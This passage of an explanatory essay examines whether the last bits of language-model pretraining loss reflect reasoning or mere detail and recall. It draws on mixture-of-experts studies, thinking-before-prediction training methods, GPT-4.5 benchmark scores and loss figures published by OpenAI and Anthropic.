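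Most of the rest describes fine detail. Henighan and colleagues also used an encoding that replaces small patches of an image with entries from a fixed list of patterns, which discards some detail. A 64-by-64 image encoded this way had an irreducible loss of about 1,050 nats, less than a sixth of the figure for the raw pixels of a 32-by-32 image, which has a quarter as many pixels. People wouldn't miss much of that detail, such as the exact shade of each patch of sky, but a coarse encoding also blurs things they would notice.

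For images, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Recognizing the subject accounts for very few nats and is most of what people want from the model, while nearly all the loss is detail. The pattern is probably less extreme in text, because a writer has already left out details like the shades of the sky. A single caption token adds about 2.6 nats to the loss, so a category worth 6.9 nats would be equivalent to about three tokens. The choice between equally good wordings is the closest equivalent in text to invisible detail, and much of the loss from it is irreducible.

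### How two models can reach the same loss

Two models can have the same loss when one has improved at inference and the other only at recall, as in the example of pronouns and surnames.

The philosophical paper *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that compression always reflects sensitivity to some kind of structure but doesn't determine which kind. It compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress what they record, but they gain different predictive power from doing so.

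Researchers can create pairs of models with equal loss and unequal reasoning by changing how a model stores and processes information. The simplest way is to give it more room for facts without increasing the computation per token. Adding an external store of facts does this, and so does a widely used design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter in every prediction. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several alternative blocks, the experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters can then grow while the number used for each token, the active parameters, stays the same.

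### Phone books and shortest paths

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) begins with two artificial tasks. In one, models memorized a phone book of made-up names and eight-digit numbers. Each number contains about 27 bits of information that reasoning cannot supply. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total number of parameters, even for mixture-of-experts models that used only 2 of their 64 experts at a time. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

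In the other task, models read a list of the connections in a network of 50 points and had to find the shortest path from one point to another. The models had not seen the test networks before, so they couldn't recall the answers. Adding experts improved performance little, while making a dense model wider helped consistently.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved a version of this contrast for single-layer models. To memorize n random examples, each represented by m numbers, a dense model needs on the order of n parameters. A mixture-of-experts model needs only about √(nm) active parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million examples and m = 100, that is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million. The router can send each example to the expert that stores its answer.

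No number of experts helps with the path problem if the model is too narrow. To tell whether a two-step path connects two points, a model has to compare all the connections of the first point with all those of the second. Information from the whole list has to pass through a vector of limited width before it reaches any expert. The width needed grows almost in proportion to the number of points, and adding experts doesn't make the vector wider.

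The team then trained models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens, one group on general text and another on mathematical text. The mixture-of-experts models did about as well on questions about facts as dense models with the same total number of parameters, but worse on common sense and mathematics. The paper's title comes from this result, but the result provides little evidence for or against the last-bits claim, because models with the same number of parameters didn't have the same loss.

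Among models with the same perplexity on held-out text, mixture-of-experts models answered more factual questions than dense models, and did about equally well on common sense and mathematics. Loss therefore predicted reasoning well in this comparison, but not recall. Since total loss was the same, the mixture-of-experts models must have made slightly worse predictions on something the tests didn't measure, perhaps grammar or phrasing.

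Another result suggests that the mixture-of-experts models relied more on memory in mathematics than the dense models did. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on problems from the training text with accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Except at the smallest sizes, mixture-of-experts models lost more accuracy on the new problems than dense models did, although both had seen each training problem only once.

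### When mathematics stops following the loss

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) made a stronger case a year later in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a large set of models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, and each token used 2 to 16 of those experts. All the models had 16 layers and trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical.

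Adding experts while keeping the active parameters fixed steadily lowered the loss on both training and held-out text. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. Scores on the mathematics test GSM8K and a harder variant, GSM-Plus, improved only up to a point, beyond which models with a lower loss could do worse. Models trained mostly on code showed the same pattern on two tests of writing short programs.

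The team also measured each model's loss on the correct answers to the mathematics problems. That loss fell at first and then rose, even as the models kept getting better at predicting text on average. The result was therefore not just a matter of how the team scored the answers.

Even small changes in loss can lower a model's average loss while its reasoning gets worse. If one token in a hundred belongs to a mathematical solution, and the loss rises by 0.05 nats on those tokens and falls by 0.01 nats on all the others, the average still falls by about 0.009 nats, which hides the setback in mathematics.

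Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token scored higher in mathematics, while trivia scores depended almost entirely on the loss. Nakamura and colleagues concluded that reasoning depends partly on how much computation a model does for each token, which the loss doesn't measure.

The researchers tried several ways to remove the decline. Letting each model answer a problem 128 times and choosing its most common answer raised scores but did not remove the decline, and further training with rewards for correct answers had the same result. The decline also remained when they removed GSM8K's practice problems and imitations of them from the training text, although the pattern changed somewhat after they added the training with rewards.

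Jelassi and colleagues had found no difference in reasoning at equal loss, so the two studies partly disagree. Jelassi and colleagues used more than 64 experts only in their narrowest models, while Nakamura and colleagues used up to 256 in wider ones, and the decline appears only when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of training text. The studies also classify HellaSwag differently, with Jelassi and colleagues treating it as reasoning and Nakamura and colleagues as memorization. Choosing a plausible ending to an everyday scene probably takes some of both, so the contrast between trivia and mathematics is the clearest evidence for a split between the two.

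### Parameters for facts, text for reasoning

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the decline to too little text per parameter. In their experiments, mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in all experts. For 125 billion tokens, that is about 6 billion parameters. In larger models, the same text is spread over more experts, so each is trained on fewer examples. An expert can learn a fact from a few examples but may need many more to learn a general method.

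This seems to conflict with *Why Larger Models Learn More*, in which only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex. But those models were dense, so the larger ones also did more computation per token. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, adding experts increased only storage.

The best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text may also differ for facts and reasoning. According to Nakamura and colleagues, Roberts and colleagues found earlier in 2025 that performance on knowledge questions improves more with model size, while performance on code improves more with additional text. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion tokens would take about as much compute as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts nearly the same loss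 for both. If Roberts and colleagues' finding holds at this scale, Chinchilla would do better on knowledge questions and the smaller model would write better code.

More text helps only with what the text contains. Nakamura and colleagues trained one of their designs, with 16 experts per layer and 2 in use, on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion:

| Training text | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
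|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion tokens | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Training on eight times as much text nearly doubled the trivia score but raised the GSM8K score by less than five points. The additional text was mostly ordinary web pages, because the team had run short of good mathematical text. Based on the published sizes of the sources, web text grew about nineteenfold, from 43 billion to roughly 830 billion tokens, while mathematical text about doubled, from 32 billion to roughly 67 billion.

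The most practical form of the detail view is that adding a large amount of ordinary web text teaches a model many more facts but makes it only slightly better at mathematics. The team tested only mathematics, so the comparison can't show that web text teaches little reasoning of other kinds. It also doesn't separate the effect of adding text from the effect of reducing the share of mathematics in the training data.

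The best shape for a model also depends on what it predicts. Henighan and colleagues varied the ratio of a model's width to its number of layers while holding its size fixed. The lowest loss came at a ratio of about 100 for language and about 5 for mathematics problems, so the best model for mathematics was much deeper and narrower. A model shaped for the lowest loss on ordinary text may therefore be too shallow for mathematics. The best ratio for images was also about 5, so the need for depth isn't specific to reasoning.

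### One architecture and one mix of text

Defenders of the last-bits claim can reply that these comparisons are artificial. Gwern had in mind making a standard model larger and training it on more of the same text, which usually improves both recall and reasoning as the loss falls.

There is good evidence that calculation and recall improve together. Henighan and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of different sizes simple questions. Asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models favored small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones began to favor multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently gave 24. Asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, medium-sized models put most of their probability on George Washington both times, and only the largest answered both questions correctly. Progress looked much alike on the multiplication question, which takes calculation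 or at least a memorized times table, and on the questions about presidents, which take recall.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured the relationship more precisely in the Pythia family. They used eight sizes of model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at several points in training, and let each model make many attempts at 128 problems from GSM8K. The pass rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They fitted it with

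−log(pass rate) = c + K × (−log p)^r

where p is the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's worked solutions, and c, K and r depend on the number of attempts. This formula fitted the results more closely than one based on training compute. Its constants also stayed about the same when the team fitted it only to models up to 100,000 times cheaper to train than the largest, although it predicted the largest model's score no better than the compute formula did.

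The probability a model assigns to a worked solution depends mostly on mathematics, so this shows that a model's loss on mathematical reasoning is closely related to its ability to reason mathematically. It doesn't show that loss on ordinary text is closely related to that ability.

Henighan and colleagues' experiments with mathematics have the same limitation. They trained models of many sizes on generated problems and tested them on easier and harder ones, including problems harder than any in the training data. At each level of difficulty, models with the same training loss did about equally well, whatever their size. But the loss counted only the answers, and each answer follows from its question. The lowest possible loss was therefore zero, and there were no surnames or choices of wording to learn, so a model had few ways to lower its loss except by solving problems or memorizing the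 easiest ones.

Even a perfect correlation between loss and reasoning scores within one family of models wouldn't show how much of the loss comes from reasoning. Suppose each model in a series has a loss 0.1 bits per token lower than the one before and scores five points higher on a reasoning test. Loss would predict the score exactly even if 0.095 bits of each reduction came from names and facts and only 0.005 from inference, as long as that proportion stayed the same. Such correlations support the view that lower loss brings better reasoning in practice, but they are compatible with reasoning making up almost any share of the loss.

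The reply also depends on a narrow definition of "one architecture". In Nakamura and colleagues' main experiments, the training text and basic design stayed the same, yet changing the number of experts was enough that mathematics scores no longer tracked loss. They also held the number of experts at 16 and varied only the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the size of the parameters' starting values. Among models with the same training loss, those with lower learning rates and smaller starting values did better at mathematics, while their trivia scores were about the same.

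## Letting a model reason before it predicts

One way to test how much of the loss comes from reasoning is to let a model write out some reasoning before it predicts each token of ordinary text. This is more direct than correlating loss with benchmark scores, which can't isolate reasoning's share of the loss. If much of the remaining loss falls on inference tokens, the model should predict the text better after reasoning, and it should improve most on those tokens. Researchers can measure the improvement in bits of loss by comparing predictions of the same tokens with and without reasoning.

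### What a thought can add

Papers in this area call a piece of reasoning a thought. The model writes it using only the preceding text and what it learned in training. The entropy of the text is the same with or without a thought, so any average gain from thinking must be a reduction in the reducible loss, as in the comparison of a small and a large model. The model can't work out by thinking which of the common surnames Peter has. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, point out that a perfect model of language would gain nothing from thinking.

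If a model predicts text better after reasoning, that shows some of its loss was reducible. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the text may be unpredictable or the model may have reasoned badly. Improvement also doesn't have to come from inference, since reasoning can help a model retrieve a stored fact it would not otherwise have used.

### Short thoughts after every token

Zelikman and colleagues believed they were the first to use general text, instead of sets of questions, to train a model to reason. They continued training Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on two collections of web pages. OpenWebMath consists of technical and mathematical pages, and C4 is a general web crawl. Each training step used eight passages of 256 tokens.

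After every token in a passage, the model wrote a short thought, for example 12 tokens long. It then made two predictions, one with the thought and one without, and a small extra network set the weight of each. This let the model discount the thoughts early in training, when they made its predictions worse.

The team trained the thoughts with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model wrote several thoughts at each position. Each thought's reward was the log probability the model gave the next few real tokens after it, minus the average for all the thoughts at that position. Zelikman and colleagues scored several tokens at once because they expected thoughts to help more with the meaning of what follows than with the exact next word.

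On average, the thoughts hardly improved prediction because they made no difference to most tokens, but they substantially lowered the loss on a small fraction of hard ones. In a page of trigonometry the team examined, the thoughts seemed to help most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem, or begin the next step of a proof.

This pattern is expected if inference tokens are rare, but it may be weaker than it looks. Choosing hard tokens by their loss under the model without thoughts would exaggerate the gain, as it would when comparing two ordinary models. Naming a theorem also takes both inference and recall, because the model has to work out which theorem applies and remember its name.

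The effect on reasoning tests was much larger than on average loss. The model's score rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, though it wasn't trained on either test. Longer thoughts brought larger gains. In an earlier experiment, Goyal and colleagues gave a model a blank pause instead of a thought, which raised its CommonsenseQA score by only about two points and lowered its GSM8K score. The models and training differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the content of the thoughts matters, not only the extra computation.

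### Long thoughts on hard tokens

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) let a model reason for up to about 8,000 tokens before predicting a single token. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. The model predicted tokens from OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with their solutions.

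Reasoning at such length before every token would take a great deal of compute, so the team trained only on tokens that were hard to predict. They ran a much smaller model over the text, calculated the entropy of its predictions and left out the positions where the entropy was very low. Training took 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, or about 256,000 predictions, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the real continuation and 0 otherwise.

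For the test, Dong and colleagues took 200 unseen samples from OmniMATH and grouped the tokens by the entropy of the original 14-billion-parameter model's predictions. Easy tokens had an entropy above 0.5, medium tokens above 1.0 and hard tokens above 1.5, so even the easy group leaves out everything the model found nearly certain. The table shows how often each model's answer was right:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
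|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After training, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Trained reasoning beat direct prediction by 3.5, 4.1 and 3.3 percentage points. Relative to the original accuracy, the gain rose from 8 percent on easy tokens to 16 percent on hard ones. With trained reasoning, the model matched a 32-billion-parameter model that didn't reason. The selection effect that may exaggerate the Quiet-STaR result doesn't affect this one, because the team grouped tokens by the model's uncertainty without looking at which token came next.

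The gain is still modest for the amount of reasoning involved. Out of 1,000 hard tokens, the trained model gets about 33 more right than before and still gets about 760 wrong. Some of the 33 may come from training on OmniMATH, so a fairer baseline would be the same model after ordinary training on the same text. Dong and colleagues trained such a model but reported only its problem-solving accuracy, which fell from 51.2 to 10.7 percent on a set of 200 mathematics problems. The model trained to reason about the next token rose to 56.3 percent on the same problems.

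Accuracy can also improve much more than loss does. Suppose a model that doesn't think gives each of eight suspects a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits on the murderer's name. With thinking, it accuses the right person 60 percent of the time, always giving the suspect it accuses a probability of 93 percent and each of the others 1 percent. Its accuracy has risen from 12.5 to 60 percent, but its average loss is still 2.7 bits, because each wrong accusation has a loss of 6.6 bits. If it wrote many thoughts and averaged their predictions, it would give the murderer about 56 percent, and the loss would fall to 0.8 bits. Overconfident reasoning can therefore keep most of what a model has worked out from showing up in its loss, and a reward for right answers doesn't discourage overconfidence.

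### Rewarding a thought for the loss it saves

A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA tied the reward directly to the loss. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define the reward for a thought c before the token x as

r = log q(x | context, c) − log q₀(x | context)

Here q is the model's prediction after the thought. The comparison prediction, q₀, comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't think. If the thought raises the probability of the real next token from 1/8 to 1/2, the reward is 2 bits. If it lowers the probability to 1/16, the reward is −1 bit. The average reward over the real next tokens equals the reduction in loss, so this method trains a model to reduce its loss as much as possible by thinking.

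Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, and 170 million tokens of text. In each document, the model reasoned before predicting only one randomly chosen token, so it trained on roughly 100,000 tokens in all. For each of these tokens, it generated 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. Because these tokens were chosen at random, the training didn't depend on anyone's idea of which tokens need reasoning.

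The team reports that average loss fell from 1.06 to 0.86 nats per token on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning texts, and from 1.77 to 1.50 on Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia reduction of 0.27 nats is close to the 0.29 that Feldman and colleagues got by giving a 360-million-parameter model a database of facts. If thinking alone produced the Wikipedia reduction, that would be strong evidence that a small model needs more than stored associations to remove a good part of its reducible loss.

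But these figures are hard to interpret. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't make clear whether the model wrote thoughts during this test, and they don't report the loss of a model given the same amount of ordinary further training. Loss also fell by more nats on Wikipedia than on the reasoning texts, although by a slightly smaller proportion. If inference were the main source of the gain, loss should have fallen more on the reasoning texts. On Wikipedia, thoughts might instead help a model retrieve stored facts.

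The test scores come with better controls. This table gives averages on mathematics and science tests:

| Further training | Text | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 34.2% |
| Ordinary prediction | Nemotron-CrossThink | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Ordinary prediction | Nemotron-CrossThink | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| Thinking before prediction | Nemotron-CrossThink | 170 million | 43.4% |
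| Thinking before prediction | Web crawl | 170 million | 42.1% |

The run with 6 billion tokens was meant to match the computation used for thinking, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Part of the gain probably comes from learning to think before answering, which developers normally teach a model later. In a longer run on a billion tokens, the thinking model led the original by 5.7 points on a similar set of tests, and by 3.2 points after both had the same further training in reasoning. For a 12-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8.

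### "Magnesium nitride can be" and "we can go over some"

Zelikman and colleagues give an example of a token that thinking made easier to predict. A web page asks what magnesium and nitrogen form when they react. The answer gives the formula for magnesium nitride and continues, "As do many active metals, magnesium nitride can be". At this point the model began a thought by writing the equation for the reaction, with magnesium and nitrogen on the left. The real text continued "formed by heating the metal". Having written down the ingredients, the model gave a higher probability to heating magnesium as the first step.

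Even this good example of a gain from thinking mixes inference, recall and copying. The prediction required inferring that the sentence was about to explain how to make the compound, and recalling that such reactions need heat. The question at the top of the page had already given a version of the equation, so the thought partly reused earlier text.

An example from Dong and colleagues shows the opposite case. A lesson on vectors explains the formulas for a vector's length and then says "we can go over some". The model reasoned at length about how such lessons usually continue and listed "examples", "steps" and "methods", all of which fit. If the writer was equally likely to use each of them, 1.6 bits of loss remain however long the model reasons, because the preceding text doesn't determine which word the writer chose.

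The thought ruled out thousands of words that don't fit, but a good model does that without thinking, so there was little reducible loss left to remove. Many high-entropy tokens are probably like this, which would explain why most hard tokens in OmniMATH stayed wrong even after training.

### From mathematical text to web pages and novels

Mathematical solutions contain unusually many tokens that follow from earlier ones. Zelikman and colleagues used OpenWebMath for most of their experiments because they expected more of its tokens to benefit from reasoning. Training on it raised the GSM8K score by 5.0 points and the CommonsenseQA score by 10.9, while training on C4 raised them by 2.2 and 6.3. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their text was mostly mathematical. Their gains of three to four points are therefore probably larger than they would be on an average web page, where fewer tokens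 need a derivation.

The average saving in loss should also be smaller where such tokens are rarer, even if the model reasons equally well. *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024), which tried the idea on an older type of network, predicts a small average effect for the same reason. It argues that mistakes in reasoning about numbers affect the loss much less than mistakes in the frequencies of the most common words. In one of its examples of improvement, "however too much money in circulation can lead to inflation", perplexity fell from 27.9 to 25.5, a saving of 0.13 bits per token.

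In *RLP*, training on web-crawl text seems to teach reasoning almost as well as training on a specialized collection, but this may not hold for ordinary pages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the text as questions and answers from web pages, which probably calls for more reasoning than a typical page. One of their sample passages, a news story about a school competition to design Christmas ornaments, is more ordinary. It stops at "The four winning classes will". The model correctly reasoned that a detail would come next, such as what the classes would receive. That thought might make "receive" more likely, but it can't supply the amount if the prize is a sum of money.

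Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, tried a similar test on fiction. They used 30 books published in 2024 or later, which the models were unlikely to have seen. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model received a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan. The team then measured how much the plan improved prediction of the real next chapter.

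Before training, the plans made perplexity about 0.06 percent worse on average. Gurung and Lapata then trained the model by rewarding plans that lowered perplexity, with the full reward for any improvement of 2 percent or more. A 2 percent improvement saves only 0.03 bits per token, but about 117 bits over a chapter of 4,000 tokens. By comparison, picking the murderer from eight suspects saves 3 bits. Despite the small savings per token, readers who compared chapters preferred the ones based on the trained model's plans on almost every measure.

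The experiment probably understates how much reasoning could help predict fiction, because the synopsis already reveals the main events. For the last chapter of a detective novel, the synopsis would name the murderer. The model also reasoned only once per chapter, so it couldn't reason about each line of dialogue before predicting it.

These results favor the value reading of the last-bits claim over the share reading. In *Quiet-STaR*, the average loss barely changed while the GSM8K score nearly doubled. The main evidence for a large share is the fall in loss that *RLP* reports, but that paper lacks the necessary controls.

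*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) comes closest to restating Gwern's view. It argues that some valuable tokens are hard to learn because the reasoning behind them can be very deep. It adds written thoughts to the training text, in training runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and reports that models then learn as much from a third of the data. But the thoughts are extra training text, so the result doesn't measure how much of the loss on the original text came from inferences the model failed to make. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) better fits the idea that only a small share of tokens need hard reasoning, because its model reasons about a small selected set and learns the low-entropy majority by ordinary prediction.

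The strongest follow-up on general text is *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2026), which rewards a model for predicting the next segment of text instead of the next token. This training improved Qwen3-8B-Base's test results by 4.6 percent. The improvement is evidence that reasoning about ordinary text helps, but it doesn't show how many bits the reasoning saved. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that predicting text is only a proxy for reasoning well, and rewards models for solving tasks instead.

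### When the reasoning is at fault

A model's failure to gain from reasoning doesn't prove that the text is unguessable, as Dong and colleagues' table shows. Before training, reasoning cut the model's accuracy on easy tokens from 41.6 to 3.3 percent. After training, the same model reached 45.1 percent on the same tokens with reasoning. Its initial accuracy was low because it was poor at this kind of reasoning, and even rewording the instructions could double that accuracy, from 3 to 6 percent.

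Training didn't remove every such failure. In one published example, a geometry solution breaks off at "Scale the small circle by a factor of". The model's reasoning mentioned the ratio of the two radii, 30/13, and included a remark that it was confused. Its final answer was "space", repeated dozens of times. The solution needed a particular number at that point, so someone who could solve the problem might well have predicted it.

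The length of the thoughts also matters. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens during training, the average test score was 11.5 percent, far below the untrained model's 34.0 percent. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the score was 42.2 percent. Quiet-STaR's thoughts were much shorter than 64 tokens, so its small average gain may partly reflect how little a model can work out in a dozen tokens. Its thoughts did help on some tokens, perhaps because the model could use its ordinary prediction when a thought didn't help.

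More capable models can also reason badly about the next token. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested two of Google's Gemini models on artificial sequences that follow a hidden arrangement, such as positions along a line. Gemini 2.5 Flash often predicted the next token much better with thinking turned off, whereas the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro often predicted worse when its thinking was limited to 128 tokens. The paper suggests that Flash may have learned the arrangement internally, but that faulty written reasoning then led it to worse predictions. Because the sequences had a learnable structure, Flash's failure to benefit from thinking doesn't show that nothing was left to predict.

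## What larger pretraining runs added in GPT-4.5 and later models

In practice, developers lower the loss by improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns only to predict text. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best public example of a model presented mainly as a larger pretraining run. By then OpenAI also sold reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. GPT-4.5 doesn't do this, so its scores give some idea of how much a lower loss helps without a long chain of thought.

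### GPT-4.5 beside GPT-4o and o3-mini

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as OpenAI's largest yet and attributes it to more compute and data, along with new architecture and optimization methods, but gives no figures for any of these. Fortune (2025) reported outside guesses of 4 to 5 trillion parameters. The Decoder reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, placed the model at the "next order of magnitude" of scale. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow similarly writes that its results are about what one would expect from ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

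OpenAI published these scores beside those of GPT-4o, its standard chat model at the time. The last column shows what fraction of GPT-4o's errors GPT-4.5 avoided:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% | 39% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 38% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 30% |
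| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 11% |

Many people concluded at the time that GPT-4.5 had improved mainly in knowledge. Fortune said general knowledge improved most, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* (2025) called the gain on SimpleQA huge but found other improvements hard to see. The scores only partly support this conclusion. The mathematics score rose by 27 points, slightly more than the score for factual recall, but the mathematics test, AIME, has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is about eight problems. Recall and science improved most when measured by errors removed. Programming improved least, both in points and in errors removed.

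Recall improved more than programming, but not clearly more than mathematics. The rise in the AIME score suggests that pretraining added more than names and facts.

o3-mini, whose price tmychow puts at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's, beat GPT-4.5 by 51 points in mathematics but trailed it by 47 on facts. Training a model to reason can thus improve competition mathematics far more than a much larger pretraining run can, but it can't supply facts the model never stored. It may help a model retrieve facts it did store, since o1 scored 47 percent on SimpleQA.

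OpenAI also advertised fewer hallucinations, meaning confident false answers. On SimpleQA, this is mostly the same gain as the increase in right answers. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the share of right answers and the hallucination rate add up to almost 100 percent. The models hardly ever declined to answer, so almost every additional right answer replaced a hallucination.

### Differences in later training

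GPT-4.5 differs from GPT-4o in more than size. OpenAI also scaled up the training after pretraining and used new techniques to train GPT-4.5 on data derived from smaller models. OpenAI didn't say which models these were, but if they included a reasoning model, GPT-4.5 could have learned some of its mathematics by imitating worked solutions.

The baseline would also make the effect of pretraining look smaller than it was. As tmychow points out, the models OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 were smaller than GPT-4 but had gained a great deal from later training. Newer text doesn't explain the improvement in recall, because both models' training data ended in October 2023, according to Willison in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*.

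Members of the team discussed the work in a recorded conversation in April 2025. The quotations in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* include the view that a lower loss on held-out text means greater intelligence, and a rule that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in scale. Half a number would then be a tenfold increase, which matches Chen's description. The team also found subtle abilities that nobody had anticipated, according to the summary in Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. This fits Gwern's view that a lower loss brings real ability, but it also means the team could forecast the loss without knowing what abilities it would bring.

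One participant said that data had replaced compute as the limit on the best models OpenAI could make. This affects how far the last-bits claim applies, because a larger model gains little on inferences that its training text rarely demonstrates.

In an interview with Big Technology, Chen said OpenAI was "seeing the same returns" from scale as before. Lockwood called the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. They could both be right about the facts, because scaling laws predict a model's loss, and a model can reach the predicted loss and still disappoint as a product.

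### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until November 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could compare GPT-4.5's loss with that of OpenAI's other models. That month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They give the loss in nats per token, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code held out of training. Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits to the loss and not go below each one until they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

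Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's losses and set OpenAI's beside an index of general capability. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the numbers:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index | Trained to reason at length |
|---|---|---|---|
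| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |

GPT-4.5's loss was 3 percent lower than GPT-4o's, and its index score was 10 points higher. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed, yet the index score rose by 22 points. Lorica (2026) attributes much of that rise to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved at nearly equal loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

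The last-bits claim is about what a base model learns, so these comparisons don't refute it. But they make the scores of finished models a poor guide to the value of each bit, unless the later training was the same. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates the size of the effect for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal base-model loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The estimate was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or a mixture. Very roughly, the other half of the progress accompanied a lower loss.

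People disagree about how to interpret the other half. Pachocki holds that methods such as reinforcement learning mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Pachocki's account is close to the last-bits claim, while Raschka's is closer to the detail view. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 is consistent with both accounts. The base model may already have been able to reason and needed only to learn when to do so, or it may have had the facts and methods while reinforcement learning taught it to combine them.

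### What the fall in 2026 bought

OpenAI's loss then began to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

Pachocki linked specific losses to abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

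This is the boldest recent claim for the value of the final bits of loss. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1. If that small drop alone had turned GPT-4 into a system that proves new theorems, Gwern would have been right about the value of the final bits.

But much else changed between those two models, above all the training to reason at length that had added 22 points to the index with no change in loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki did at least make his prediction, a range of 0.68 to 0.70, in advance.

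It's also unclear whether these are the last bits, because the lowest achievable loss on this code is unknown. If it is 0.6 nats, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible loss. If it is 0.3, the drop removed only about a quarter.

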